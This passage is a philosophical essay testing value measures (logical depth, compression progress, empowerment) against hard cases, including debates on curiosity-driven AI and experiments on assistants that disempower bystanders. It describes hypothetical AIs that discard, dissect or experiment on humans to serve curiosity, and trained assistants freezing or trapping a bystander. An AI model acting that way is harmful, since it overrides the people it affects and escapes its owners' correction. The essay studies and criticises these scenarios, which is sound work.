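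The egalitarian rule has a problem whichever way we treat the dead. If we leave them out, we can satisfy the rule by killing the person with a depth of 3, which raises the minimum from 3 to 10. If we count them as zero, the minimum falls to zero as soon as anyone dies, and after that the rule ranks better and worse lives for the survivors equally.

The Nashian result also depends on the unit used to measure depth. If we use a unit ten times as large, the three people have depths of 1, 1 and 0.3. The product is then 0.3 before the policy and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 after it, so the policy becomes an improvement. This reversal can happen because the dead twin is left out, so a product of three numbers is compared with a product of two. Counting the twin as zero prevents this, but then one death makes the whole product zero.

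Whether the depths of unlike things add up depends on the type of computer. This was part of the answer when someone asked Bennett whether the pull-tab was as complex as the civilisation that made it. A serial machine performs computations one after another, so their times add up, but a sufficiently parallel machine performs them all at once, so the total time is that of the slowest one. On such a parallel machine, the global score in the example would be 10 both before and after the policy, and helping the third person would have no value until their depth exceeded 10.

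Bennett adds that one machine may need roughly the square of the time another needs. This can reverse the ranking that the additive rule gives. Two people with depths of 8 and 6 have a total of 14, while two with depths of 10 and 3 have a total of 13. On a machine where each depth is squared, the totals are 100 and 109, so the second pair ranks higher. Vidal and Delahaye want a standard for beings that might build very different computers from ours, so they would need to say which machine counts, and why.

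### Geniuses and equal rights

Vidal and Delahaye admit that a strict application of their theory would "at first sight" assign more value to a genius than to the average person. They observe that we generally assume all human lives have equal value, and that denying this would seem to create serious social and political difficulties. Regarding all humans as having equal rights seems to them the solution most compatible with democracy, "and hence global social efficiency".

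It is unclear whether this appeal to equal rights is based on the theory itself. If it is, the argument must be that societies with equal rights preserve and create more organised complexity. Vidal and Delahaye argue this way about dictatorship. They say we should prefer totalitarian societies if they turned out to be better at preserving and creating complexity, although democracies seem much more favourable to diversity, art and science. The case for equal rights would depend on the evidence in the same way.

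Equal rights would also leave people unequal in value. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a genius and an average person. If nobody will find out how the doctor chose, the choice cannot cause social difficulties. Efficiency then gives the doctor no reason to toss a coin, and the theory favours the genius.

The appeal to equality is more secure if it rests on a belief from outside the theory, that people are equals whatever their depth. But then organised complexity is not the only foundation of Vidal and Delahaye's ethics, and they would need a second principle to determine when equality overrides depth and who is entitled to it. Their remark is about humans, and depth alone doesn't explain why equality should apply to all humans and to no other animals.

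A better reply might be to deny that the genius is much deeper. Bennett thought the Alhambra might be only a little deeper than the pull-tab, because both contain evidence of the same biological and cultural evolution. A genius and an average person also share nearly all of their history, and a few decades of exceptional thinking may add little depth. This reply would make all humans nearly equal in value without appealing to anything outside the theory, but it would also make them nearly equal to the pull-tab.

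### When a person's history begins

Vidal and Delahaye ask whether the history of a human being starts at the person's birth, their parents' birth, the origin of life or the origin of the universe. They leave the question open and note that it also arises for some other theories.

A newborn's score depends heavily on when we start counting its history. If we start at birth, the baby has almost no history and scores close to zero, while an 80-year-old has a lifetime of learning. If we start at the origin of life, about four billion years ago, the baby has almost all of the same history as the 80-year-old. Supposing for simplicity that depth grew evenly over time, 80 years of life would add only two parts in a hundred million.

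Bennett's account supports the earlier starting point, since a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the history of life. The newborn then has a high score, but so do a flake of its skin and a bacterium, whose ancestry is just as long.

Bennett calls an object *y* deep relative to an object *x* if all the near-shortest programs that compute *y* from *x* are slow. We can therefore measure the newborn's depth relative to its parents, which treats everything up to their generation as given, or without taking anything as given. Both quantities are legitimate, and they may be very different, but the mathematics does not determine which one we should use.

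Vidal and Delahaye seem to need to measure depth both with and without ancestry. They say that every human being has a depth that is "clearly very high", which is true of newborns only if we include their ancestry. But their concession about geniuses makes sense only if differences that arise within a single lifetime are large enough to matter, and those differences almost vanish if we measure from the origin of life.

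A newborn might be valued for everything it will go on to learn. Bennett distinguishes this kind of potential from depth. He calls an object "ambitious" if running it as a program starts a long computation. Such an object need not be deep, because it contains no evidence that anyone has already done the computation. A baby's future therefore counts under the imperative to augment complexity. This gives considerable value to a healthy baby, but not to a baby with a fatal illness who will live for a week. If we count from birth, the dying baby has hardly any past or future, so the theory underweights it even if it is in severe pain.

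### Rarity among possible arrangements

Another proposal locates value in complex specified information and avoids the discount for common beings. An arrangement of parts has complex specified information if it is improbable, satisfies requirements that are independent of it, and can therefore perform some function. Almost any random arrangement of an aeroplane's parts would be improbable, but very few could fly. The chemist Leslie Orgel used a similar idea in 1973 to distinguish living things from crystals, which are orderly but simple, and from random mixtures of polymers, which are complex but meet no specification.

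William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, used the term to argue that a designer explains some features of living things better than chance and natural processes do. Those who now propose it as a kind of value say they make no claims about origins and do not criticise evolutionary mechanisms. We can accept this separation, because an eye may be valuable for what it does whether or not anyone designed it.

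Their main argument is that complex specified information resembles moral goodness, beauty and knowledge in three respects. It comes in degrees. It is rare, since there are many more ways to be dead than alive, just as there are many more ways to write a bad story than a good one. It also involves a norm, since a heart ought to pump blood and malfunctions if it doesn't. These resemblances are real, but an efficient instrument of torture also has all three features. Few arrangements of metal would do its job, some do it better than others, and it can malfunction. If its organisation makes it valuable, that value is unrelated to whether anyone should want it to exist.

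Rarity here means rarity among possible arrangements, not among existing things. Only 4 of the 2,598,960 possible poker hands are royal flushes, however many people have been dealt one. Likewise, a sparrow has as much complex specified information in a world with a billion sparrows as it would if it were the last one. The twins in the earlier example would each keep their full score if we added the scores together.

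The norm of proper function is more worrying. On this view, disease degrades some of a body's complex specified information, and that information is at least part of what makes a living thing valuable. A woman who was born blind, or who cannot have children, has a body that lacks one of the functions by which the theory evaluates it. Since the value comes in degrees, she seems to have less of it than her sighted or fertile sister. A defender could reply that the norm applies to organs rather than people, so her eyes can work badly without making her worth less. The proponents also allow that life may be valuable for other reasons. But if those other reasons make the sisters equal, a person's moral status does not come from complex specified information.

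## The view that interesting and novel things are worth more

Unlike an object's logical depth, how interesting it is depends on the observer. A proof that delights a student may bore the teacher who has taught it for thirty years. In Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress, a thing is interesting to an observer for as long as the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly.

### Beauty, interest and reward

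The theory starts with an observer that stores a record of everything it has sensed and done, and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that record. Schmidhuber then defines beauty, interestingness and reward in terms of the number of bits the observer needs. Among comparable things, the most beautiful to an observer is the one it can currently encode in the fewest bits. Interestingness is the rate at which beauty changes, so a thing is interesting while the number of bits is falling. The reward is the number of bits saved when the observer's method of compression improves:

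reward = C(old method, history) − C(new method, history),

where C is the number of bits needed to encode the whole history so far. Both methods have to encode the same history, because new observations make the record longer and would otherwise hide the progress.

A beautiful thing can therefore be boring. A face with simple proportions stays beautiful after we have worked out what makes it so, but we have nothing more to learn from it. Schmidhuber also considers which song a listener should play next. A song they have just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds arbitrary, so they should choose one with a pattern they don't yet know but can pick up quickly. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most listeners cannot hear its structure, and adds that people who have studied it tend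 to like it more.

The theory also covers skills. Schmidhuber learned to juggle three balls as an adult, and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he made progress. His daughter grinned the same way when she first stood on her own. Most people know this pleasure in making progress, and it is the best evidence that the theory describes something we care about.

### A week on the farm

Suppose an observer watches the dairy farmer who milks the same herd at the same hours every day. The record of each day takes 1,000 bits, so after a week the observer has 7,000. On the seventh evening, the observer notices that the days follow a timetable. The timetable takes 1,000 bits to write down, and each day then needs only 50 more to record departures from it, such as a cow that refused to come in. The week now takes 1,000 + 7 × 50 = 1,350 bits.

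| End of | Bits with the old method | Bits with the new method | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 6 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Day 7, when the observer finds the timetable | 7,000 | 1,350 | 5,650 |
| Day 8 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Day 3,650 | 183,500 | 183,500 | 0 |

The observer gets all its reward on one evening. The farmer lives for ten more years, but the observer gets no reward from any of those days unless it finds a further pattern. This would be true even if every evening included an hour of joy or of severe pain, because that hour would be part of the timetable the observer already knows.

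### Predicting the next discovery

In this example, the observer finds out how much there was to learn only after learning it. A machine that has to decide what to study next needs an estimate in advance. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) therefore defines interestingness as the compression progress a system can expect to make with more effort.

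They add a new object to what the system already knows, and look for the shortest program that reproduces both within a limited running time. Raising the limit allows shorter programs, and each sudden drop in length is a breakthrough. Noise never produces a breakthrough. If the object has a pattern of its own, the system can shorten the object's description. The most interesting objects also shorten the description of what the system knew before, as the law of gravity did for centuries of planetary observations.

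Their main result is that the chance of another breakthrough depends mostly on how recent the last one was. If the search has reached point *t* and the last breakthrough came at point *m*, the chance of another is roughly

2^−(*t* − *m*),

apart from a correction that grows slowly with the length of the data. Each further step without progress halves the chance. The steps are bits of complexity in the system's model, not hours, and most of the corresponding running times are far beyond any physical computer. But the same trend appeared when Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran experiments on three simple kinds of universal computer. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter.

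The forecast also depends on the kind of objects the system expects to meet. A system that expects objects with short programs can expect considerably more progress than one that expects the objects themselves to be short. If it also assumes those programs run quickly, it should expect almost no further progress, because it would probably have found a fast program already.

This seems a sensible way to decide where to direct research effort. As a measure of what people are worth, it would be harsher than the original theory. Someone who has been happily married for forty years may know their spouse so well that the spouse hasn't surprised them for a long time. Under the original formula, the spouse brings them no reward this year. Under the new definition, they can also expect little reward next year, and even less if the marriage is more settled.

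### Who learns and who is learned about

Both versions credit progress to the observer and treat whatever it observes as data. Suppose two patients are in equally severe pain. One has a kidney stone, which the doctor has seen a thousand times, and the other has a disease that nobody has described. Only the second patient offers the doctor any compression progress. A doctor who cared about nothing else would have no reason to treat the first patient, and might postpone curing the second until they had learned enough from the disease.

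This view also undervalues people whom the observer cannot understand. In Schmidhuber's theory, an observer loses interest in things that seem likely to stay incompressible, and in things whose patterns would take more effort to learn than others. After a stroke, a man's speech might be so garbled that a carer would need months to learn to follow it. A carer guided by compression progress would spend that time with a resident who was easier to understand. If nobody could ever learn to follow the man, he would be as boring as white noise by this standard, although he might know exactly what he wanted to say.

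We could avoid some of these results by counting what a person learns and ignoring what others learn about them. The farmer may be fascinated by cows that bore everyone else. This is a much better theory, and close to the common view that understanding is part of a good life. But it still assigns no value to enjoying what one has already mastered. A juggler who has kept three balls in the air for twenty years scores zero for it. A woman with dementia may need more bits to encode her past this year than last year, because she has forgotten what connected the events. Her reward is then negative, even on an afternoon she spends happily in the garden.

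### Whether contented people are missing something

The case for novelty is more persuasive if novelty is one good among several. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as perhaps the three most important human qualities, and holds that losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future. He thinks that boredom evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but that we now want novelty for its own sake. A machine that wanted only paperclips would look for the most efficient way to make them and then repeat it forever without getting bored.

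Yudkowsky does not want everything to be novel. We should not tire of breathing, or of changing our beliefs when the evidence changes. Activities between these extremes ought to vary, and the variation has to teach us something. Playing the same level of a video game for eternity would be a poor existence even if the colours were slightly different each time. Many people will agree that a civilisation whose members all did this would have lost something, however much those members enjoyed the game.

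Some of the essay's first readers doubted that this is a general human value. One commented that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that when they want something new, such as a car, it is for status. Another pointed out that people enjoy bowling and can play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times. A third answered that these lives probably vary more from year to year than they seem to, and that real repetition would be unbearable.

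That may be true of most people, but then novelty matters because they are miserable without it. If someone is content with the same walk and the same supper every day, it is unclear for whom the repetition is bad. Yudkowsky can still count their contentment as valuable, because he thinks that human values are complex and that boredom is only one of them, but someone who measures value by interestingness alone cannot.

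### Faces like one's own

Schmidhuber's explanation of why people prefer faces similar to their own would be an uncomfortable basis for valuing people. According to Schmidhuber, seeing our own face in the mirror every day shifts our stored prototype of a face towards it, so similar faces take fewer bits to encode.

The evidence he gives for this is thin. He cites sources for the idea that faces near the prototype look beautiful, including Francis Galton's composite portraits of 1878, which combined pictures of many people into one, but none for the preference for faces like one's own or for the influence of the mirror. Most of us spend far more time looking at other people than at ourselves, so the same reasoning could predict a preference for the faces of our family or our neighbours. Relatives tend to look alike, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of the mirror from the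 effect of growing up with family.

Even if the explanation is correct, beauty and interestingness would rank strangers in opposite orders. Suppose a face from the observer's home town takes 200 bits to encode and a face from a distant country takes 500. The observer would find the neighbour more beautiful but the foreigner more interesting, because learning a second prototype would reduce the 500 bits to 200. After that, the two would be equally beautiful and neither would be interesting. If either score measured a person's worth, the foreigner's worth would have changed because the observer had become familiar with similar faces.

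### How to manufacture progress

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports that Steve Rayhawk noticed that the theory makes something very similar to noise extremely interesting, even though it was supposed to explain why we find noise boring. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that expands a short random number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose the seed is 256 bits long and the sequence is a million. An observer that does not know the seed has to store the whole sequence. If it then looks up the seed, it can replace the million bits with 256 bits and a short program. It earns nearly a million bits of reward for something that would bore almost anyone, well over a hundred times as much as it earned by working out the farmer's timetable.

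Looks shows that the objection depends on how the observer counts computing time. If time doesn't count, the observer could already have used a short program that tries every possible seed until one fits the beginning of the sequence, so looking up the seed saves nothing. Schmidhuber also suggests a measure on which halving the running time counts the same as saving one bit. Looks calculates that on this measure the seed saves only about the logarithm of its length, or around 8 bits for a 256-bit seed. But no real machine could try 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and Schmidhuber designed the theory for observers with limited computing power, so the objection still holds for those observers.

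Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Schmidhuber in person. In *AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of a 2016 talk, he recalls Schmidhuber telling an early conference on the future of AI that the only goal an AI needed was to get better at compressing data about its environment, because science and art both improve compression. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the best way to pursue this goal would be to build a device that encrypts long streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

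If Yudkowsky remembers this correctly, Schmidhuber was proposing compression progress as a final goal and not just as a drive that helps a machine learn. A curious robot that also has other rewards might waste some time on encrypted streams, but an AI with no other goal could keep building devices to generate them for as long as it had materials. Once the devices produced more compression progress than people did, the AI would have no use for scientists, artists or anyone else.

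Schmidhuber discussed the problem with Looks, who thanks both him and Rayhawk, but Schmidhuber does not seem to have published a direct reply. His later work suggests a partial one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber write that an experienced system could learn what kinds of data tend to be worth studying, and give up early on data it knows is mostly noise. This would help with an ordinary noisy screen. It might make things worse with Yudkowsky's device, since a system that knows the key is coming has good reason to expect a huge breakthrough.

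Looks proposes to weight compression progress by the importance of the data. Pseudorandom sequences would get a weight of zero, while faces and the knowledge in books would get more. Schmidhuber's formal framework allows something similar, because it can add external rewards to the curiosity reward. Either change would deal with the encrypted streams. But someone then has to decide which data are important, and the number of bits saved doesn't determine that. If they give weight to faces because people matter, their reason for valuing people comes from something other than compression progress.

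### Musk's curious AI

The mission of xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, is to understand the universe. Musk thinks an AI with this goal would preserve humanity because humans are interesting. He hopes that curiosity would lead an AI to protect people, but he does not claim that being interesting is what makes them matter.

In February 2026 he explained the argument to Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison on the Dwarkesh Podcast. It goes roughly like this:

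1. To understand the universe, a mind has to exist and be curious, so it will want intelligence to last and to spread.
2. A curious mind will want to see how humanity develops, and it can't if humanity is gone.
3. Exterminating people would free up enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells.
4. The extra robots would be identical to those the AI already had, so they would add very little of interest.
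5. The AI would therefore gain almost nothing, and would lose "the information associated with humanity".

The argument is better than it may sound, because it doesn't require humans to be the most interesting things in the universe. Suppose the AI has a million identical robots and could get a thousand more by exterminating us. Given one robot's design, describing the whole fleet takes only the number of robots. Both 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 take 20 bits to write, so the extra robots wouldn't make the description longer. The AI could also build the robots later, but it could not easily recover a civilisation it had destroyed. If it is unsure what it will want to know, it has a reason to keep what it cannot replace. Musk adds that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them, and he presents his conclusion only as probable.

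However, the calculation only works if the robots are identical. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why the AI would not make its robots different from each other, and adds that Musk compares humanity only with trivial alternatives. Humans are more interesting than rocks, but an AI that wanted to maximise interest would compare us with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Patel suggested to Musk that we may not be as interesting as what the AI could turn us into.

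Musk could answer that the AI can build its varied robots elsewhere and leave the Earth alone. Patel described such a future in the interview, with humans still on Earth and a million varieties of robots in their own star systems. This is probably the best reply, but it works only if the Earth is a negligible part of the AI's resources. While the AI is still confined to the Earth, its robots would compete with us directly.

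### Interest without kindness

An AI could also find people interesting and still treat them terribly. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, published in July 2023 soon after Musk first described the plan, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely fare well as a result. He imagined an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. Musk's premise about the robots supports this worry. If more of the same adds little, then once four billion people are flourishing, an AI would learn less from another four billion in the same condition than from four billion in a very different one.

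People also lose interest in a subject once they have learned what they wanted to know. Alexander notes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they returned to other experiments, such as measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's mathematical result implies that the longer an AI had studied human happiness without a breakthrough, the less it should expect to gain from continuing.

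A defender can reply that humanity is not a fixed set of data, since people keep writing books and founding religions, but then our safety depends on continuing to surprise the AI. A village that lived as its grandparents did would have little protection, and so would a peaceful world that had solved its main problems and settled down to enjoy the result. Musk seems to accept something like this for our own world. In the same interview, he speculated that if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it would end it if it became boring.

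An AI might not need living people to satisfy its curiosity. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand of us, learn the basic principles and then run simulations that take little compute, or replace us with intelligent lizards when it had finished. If the most complex thing about us turned out to be how our fingerprints form, the AI could grow fingers in vats. Alexander's most extreme example is an AI that judges how interesting something is by its complexity and prefers random noise to humans. An AI that valued compression progress would avoid that mistake, but it could still replace us with Yudkowsky's encryption devices.

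Mowshowitz also separates two goals that Musk conflates, understanding the universe and observing interesting things. An AI that wants to know where humanity will go could most easily find out by stopping humanity from changing. Neither goal gives an AI a reason to care how our lives go for us. In Schmidhuber's terms, an AI that wanted a world it could describe briefly would be maximising beauty, and would have a reason to simplify us. If it always wanted more to discover, it would be maximising interestingness, and might prefer us in constant turmoil.

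Musk told Patel that he did not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. That makes a mistake about the AI's goal more serious. Alexander would rather begin with an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. In 2023 remarks that Alexander quotes, Musk objects to the usual alternative because anyone who programs a morality into an AI has to decide whose morality it will be. This is a fair concern, but choosing curiosity is also a choice about what the AI should value, and Alexander observes that Musk could not reverse it.

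Musk has continued to defend the idea. According to a digest in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (October 2026), he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a truth-seeking and curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. He also compared our future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which people watch but don't try to rule. A reserve can preserve a species while many of its animals are hungry or ill, and an observer who wanted an undisturbed sample would have a reason not to help them.

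Musk proposes a different goal in another digest, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (December 2026). He suggests that humans may turn out to be the program that starts up a digital superintelligence, but he still sides with humanity and says an AI could aim to maximise humanity's collective freedom of action. This goal concerns what people can do, so the farmer could still have value after the AI had learned the timetable.

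## The view that having more control over the future is better

An AI that aimed to maximise people's freedom of action would need some way to measure it. One candidate is empowerment, which is based on how much an agent could influence what it later perceives. To motivate the idea, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, ask whether people would rather be rich or poor, healthy or sick, free or in prison, and whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people can answer without a specific goal in mind, and Salge and his co-authors think this is because people like to be prepared.

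If we turn this drive into a measure of value, a life goes better the more control the person has. The dairy farmer does fairly well by this measure, because it doesn't matter whether an observer can predict the farmer's days. The farmer's neighbour leads almost the same life, but this similarity doesn't lower the neighbour's score.

### Empowerment and effective empowerment

If A stands for an agent's actions and S for what it senses afterwards, then

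empowerment = max I(A; S),

where the maximum runs over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Klyubin and colleagues often let the agent look several steps ahead, in which case A is a whole sequence of actions and S is what the agent senses at the end. Many later papers replace what the agent senses with the state of the world.

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. Suppose a woman's house has four doors, each opening onto a different street, and she always leaves by the front door. Her empowerment over which street she ends up in is 2 bits. Effective empowerment leaves out the maximum and uses the actions people actually take, so hers is zero. It would be 1 bit if she used the front and back doors equally often, and 2 bits if she used all four equally often.

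People with fixed routines therefore do much worse under effective empowerment. The farmer could sell the herd tomorrow, and this option still adds to the farmer's empowerment, but an observer who already knows what the farmer will do learns nothing from watching. Persuading the farmer to skip the milking at random could raise the farmer's effective empowerment.

### What one bit is worth

If the outcome of every action is certain, an agent that can reach and tell apart *n* outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ *n* bits. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 squares that could step in four directions or stay where it was. Its empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 bits, where it could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it could reach 46.

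| Options before | Options after | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 1,025 | 0.0014 |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 1 |

On this scale, an extra option adds much more value when it goes to someone who has few. A person with two options gains about 400 times as many bits from a third as a person with 1,024 gains from one more. This fits the common view that a second job offer matters more than a fiftieth.

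Measured in bits, going from 2 options to 4 counts the same as going from 1,024 to 2,048. In practice, options often multiply this way, because each additional independent yes-or-no decision doubles the number of possible outcomes. Someone who installs ten lamps with separate switches can produce 1,024 lighting arrangements and gains 10 bits. A prisoner who is allowed to leave the cell or stay gains 1 bit, unless we look far enough ahead to include what they could do outside.

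Losses are measured the same way. Taking away a person's only choice, between two options, removes 1 bit, as does reducing someone else's options from 2,048 to 1,024. If we add up everyone's bits, doubling the options of a person who already has a thousand makes up for the first loss.

### Helping people without knowing what they want

An assistant that has to guess a person's goal may work toward the wrong one. The best practical argument for empowerment is that an assistant can increase it without guessing. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to programmers. Existing coding assistants often suggest a large block of code that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of human-written code was. They trained their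 assistant to complete the predictable part and stop where the uncertainty passed a threshold, because the programmer probably has a decision to make there.

In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the accepted characters.

This is encouraging evidence that empowerment can stand in for helpfulness in one kind of work. It doesn't show that control is good in itself, because the programmers presumably wanted finished programs. The method also treats all predictable work as a chore. Ellis and colleagues say that people who write boilerplate code have low empowerment because their actions "are easily predicted". Most programmers are happy to hand over boilerplate, but a potter might love preparing the clay even though it is the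 same every time, and a monk would not want an assistant to finish his prayers.

If two people eat the same soup for supper, but one chose it from a full larder and the other was given it by a prison guard, many of us think the first person is better off even if both enjoy the soup equally. The argument that control is good in itself starts from examples like this. People also change their minds, so options they don't want today may matter to them later. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, go further and call the ability to pursue diverse goals "essential for wellbeing", but they don't test this claim.

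Even if empowerment is an essential part of wellbeing, it need not be the only part. A patient in constant pain who can choose between 1,024 films has 10 bits of empowerment. If the pain stopped and she had the same choice of films, she would be better off, but her empowerment would still be 10 bits.

### Which options matter

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also judge how well people are doing by what they are able to do, a view called the capability approach. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished. That person would also have more empowerment, because they could eat.

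The capability approach and empowerment differ on which abilities to count. Sen pointed out that it would be odd to call two people equally free if one chooses between three good things and the other between three terrible ones. Both have an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Nussbaum lists central capabilities that every society should secure for its members, including bodily health, play and having attachments to other people. Being able to switch ten lamps on and off would contribute very little to any of these.

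The capability approach requires someone to decide which capabilities to list. Heitzig and Potham note that this is difficult, and prefer to count any condition that a human might want. Their worry is reasonable, especially for an AI that serves people with very different values. But choosing to count all outcomes equally also means deciding how much a lamp matters compared with leaving prison.

The capability approach and empowerment also differ in what a low score means. In the capability approach, if a woman in a wheelchair can't enter the library, her lack of access is a reason to build a ramp. The same is true if we use empowerment to measure how well someone's life is going. But if we use it to measure how much a person is worth, or try to maximise total empowerment, we may have a reason to rescue an able-bodied person from a fire before her.

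### People who score low

Some low scores follow from the definition, while others depend on what the modeller counts as an action, what the agent can sense and how far ahead the calculation extends.

Newborns can cry, suck and kick, but they notice few of the effects, so they have very little empowerment over the next minute. Over the next thirty years, a healthy baby may have more than its grandparents, though a baby with a fatal illness gains nothing from the longer horizon. The horizon affects adults' scores too. In the maze, an agent that looks one step ahead has the same score in a small locked room as in an open field, provided the walls are at least a step away. If the door doesn't stay locked, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every square from every other, so all squares score the same. The longer horizon gives the room a lower score only if the door stays locked.

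How much control a person with severe motor impairments is measured as having depends heavily on what counts as an action. Suppose a man can move only one finger, and at each step he either presses a switch or doesn't. Over twenty steps he has at most 20 bits of control, while someone who can make 32 distinguishable movements could have 100. But if the switch controls a speech device, a modeller could treat whole sentences as his actions and find that he can bring about most of what his neighbours can.

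An agent's empowerment also depends on what it can sense. When Klyubin and colleagues put a movable box in an empty grid, being near the box increased an agent's empowerment only if the agent could perceive it, even though the box moved the same way in both cases. A blind woman who rearranges her garden by touch would therefore score lower if the modeller represented her senses with only a camera's view of the garden and left out touch.

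Some people act through carers. A paralysed woman asks her carer to open or close the window. If the carer always does what she asks, she has 1 bit of control over the window. If the carer gets it wrong one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits. If the carer always does the opposite, she has 1 bit again, because her requests still determine what happens. That control would be of some use to her only if she worked out the pattern.

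A man who is fully conscious but can't move at all, even his eyes, has zero empowerment if actions are bodily movements. Salge and his co-authors write that zero empowerment is "equivalent to the agent's death". Building this equivalence into a robot is sensible because it leads the robot to avoid being destroyed or getting stuck, but it is an appalling judgement about the man. The formula allows a modeller to give him a positive score by counting his decisions about what to think as actions and his awareness of those thoughts as sensing, but it doesn't require the modeller to do so.

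No such choice helps a girl with a profound cognitive disability whose parents notice when she is hungry, cold or bored and deal with it before she does anything. She may be very happy, but almost nothing that happens to her depends on what she does. Her empowerment is therefore low, and her parents could raise it by waiting for her to cry before they respond.

Monks are a more complicated case. Salge and his co-authors specify that the calculation treats the agent as free to act, not bound by any strategy. A vow therefore doesn't lower a monk's score as long as he could break it, whereas a locked gate would lower it a great deal. Giving away his money also lowers his score, since he can no longer spend it. His effective empowerment is lower still, because he follows the same timetable every day. An assistant maximising either quantity would have a reason to tempt him with possessions or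 distractions, and neither calculation would take into account that he came to the monastery to get away from them.

### When one person's control limits another's

People also limit each other's control. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and tried to maximise its own empowerment, measured as influence over that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and held the weaker one back, but when they were similarly strong, both could get upright. If one agent instead tried to maximise the other's empowerment, the weaker one could get upright in many cases where it would have failed alone.

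They also simulated a flock of 125 agents that each controlled their own heading. Under an ordinary flocking rule, the agents came to fly in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions. Shah and colleagues emphasise that the results depend on what the agents sense, so a flock that cared about its shared destination might behave differently. But with the senses used in this simulation, moving together counts as a loss of control, so a measure of this kind would be a poor guide to the value of groups that act in unison, such as choirs.

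*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) asks what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves only one user. In its experiments, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when they reach it, a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. During training, the assistant gets no reward for the bystander's control.

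Yang and colleagues define bystander disempowerment as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, summed over a whole run with later steps counting slightly less. The assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. Their reference is an assistant that acts at random, and they look three steps ahead.

They generated 100 layouts for each of four types of assistant and trained each type separately on two objectives. One was to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost control.

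| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The overall range of 27–96% combines 27–56% for empowerment with 49–96% for goal inference. The difference between the objectives is statistically significant only for the two more capable assistants. The assistant that inferred goals seems to have treated the bystander's movements as interference and used its power to freeze the bystander. The assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, which probably gave it less reason to freeze them. This is a point in favour of empowerment, at least compared with the alternative tested.

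The assistants could also cause harm without freezing anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant didn't move the box because freeing the bystander would not help the user. The second case counts as disempowerment only because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant.

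The percentages also need some caution because the definition counts any fall in the bystander's control, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect might still appear to reduce it in many layouts. The contrast between the two objectives on the same layouts is better evidence than the rates themselves. Another problem is that effective empowerment should depend on what people actually do, but the researchers estimate it by trying every first move equally often and then letting everyone move at random. Their estimate is closer to a measure of how restricted the bystander's movements are.

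In a further test with 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106, so the rate can go well above 56%. The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too, and Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two. The bystander gained control in 52% of those 106 layouts and saw no significant change in the rest. However, the user reached significantly fewer goals across the 106. A sum also counts every bit equally, so the assistant could still take away one person's only choice to give another person a thousandth.

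### Counting goals that people can reach

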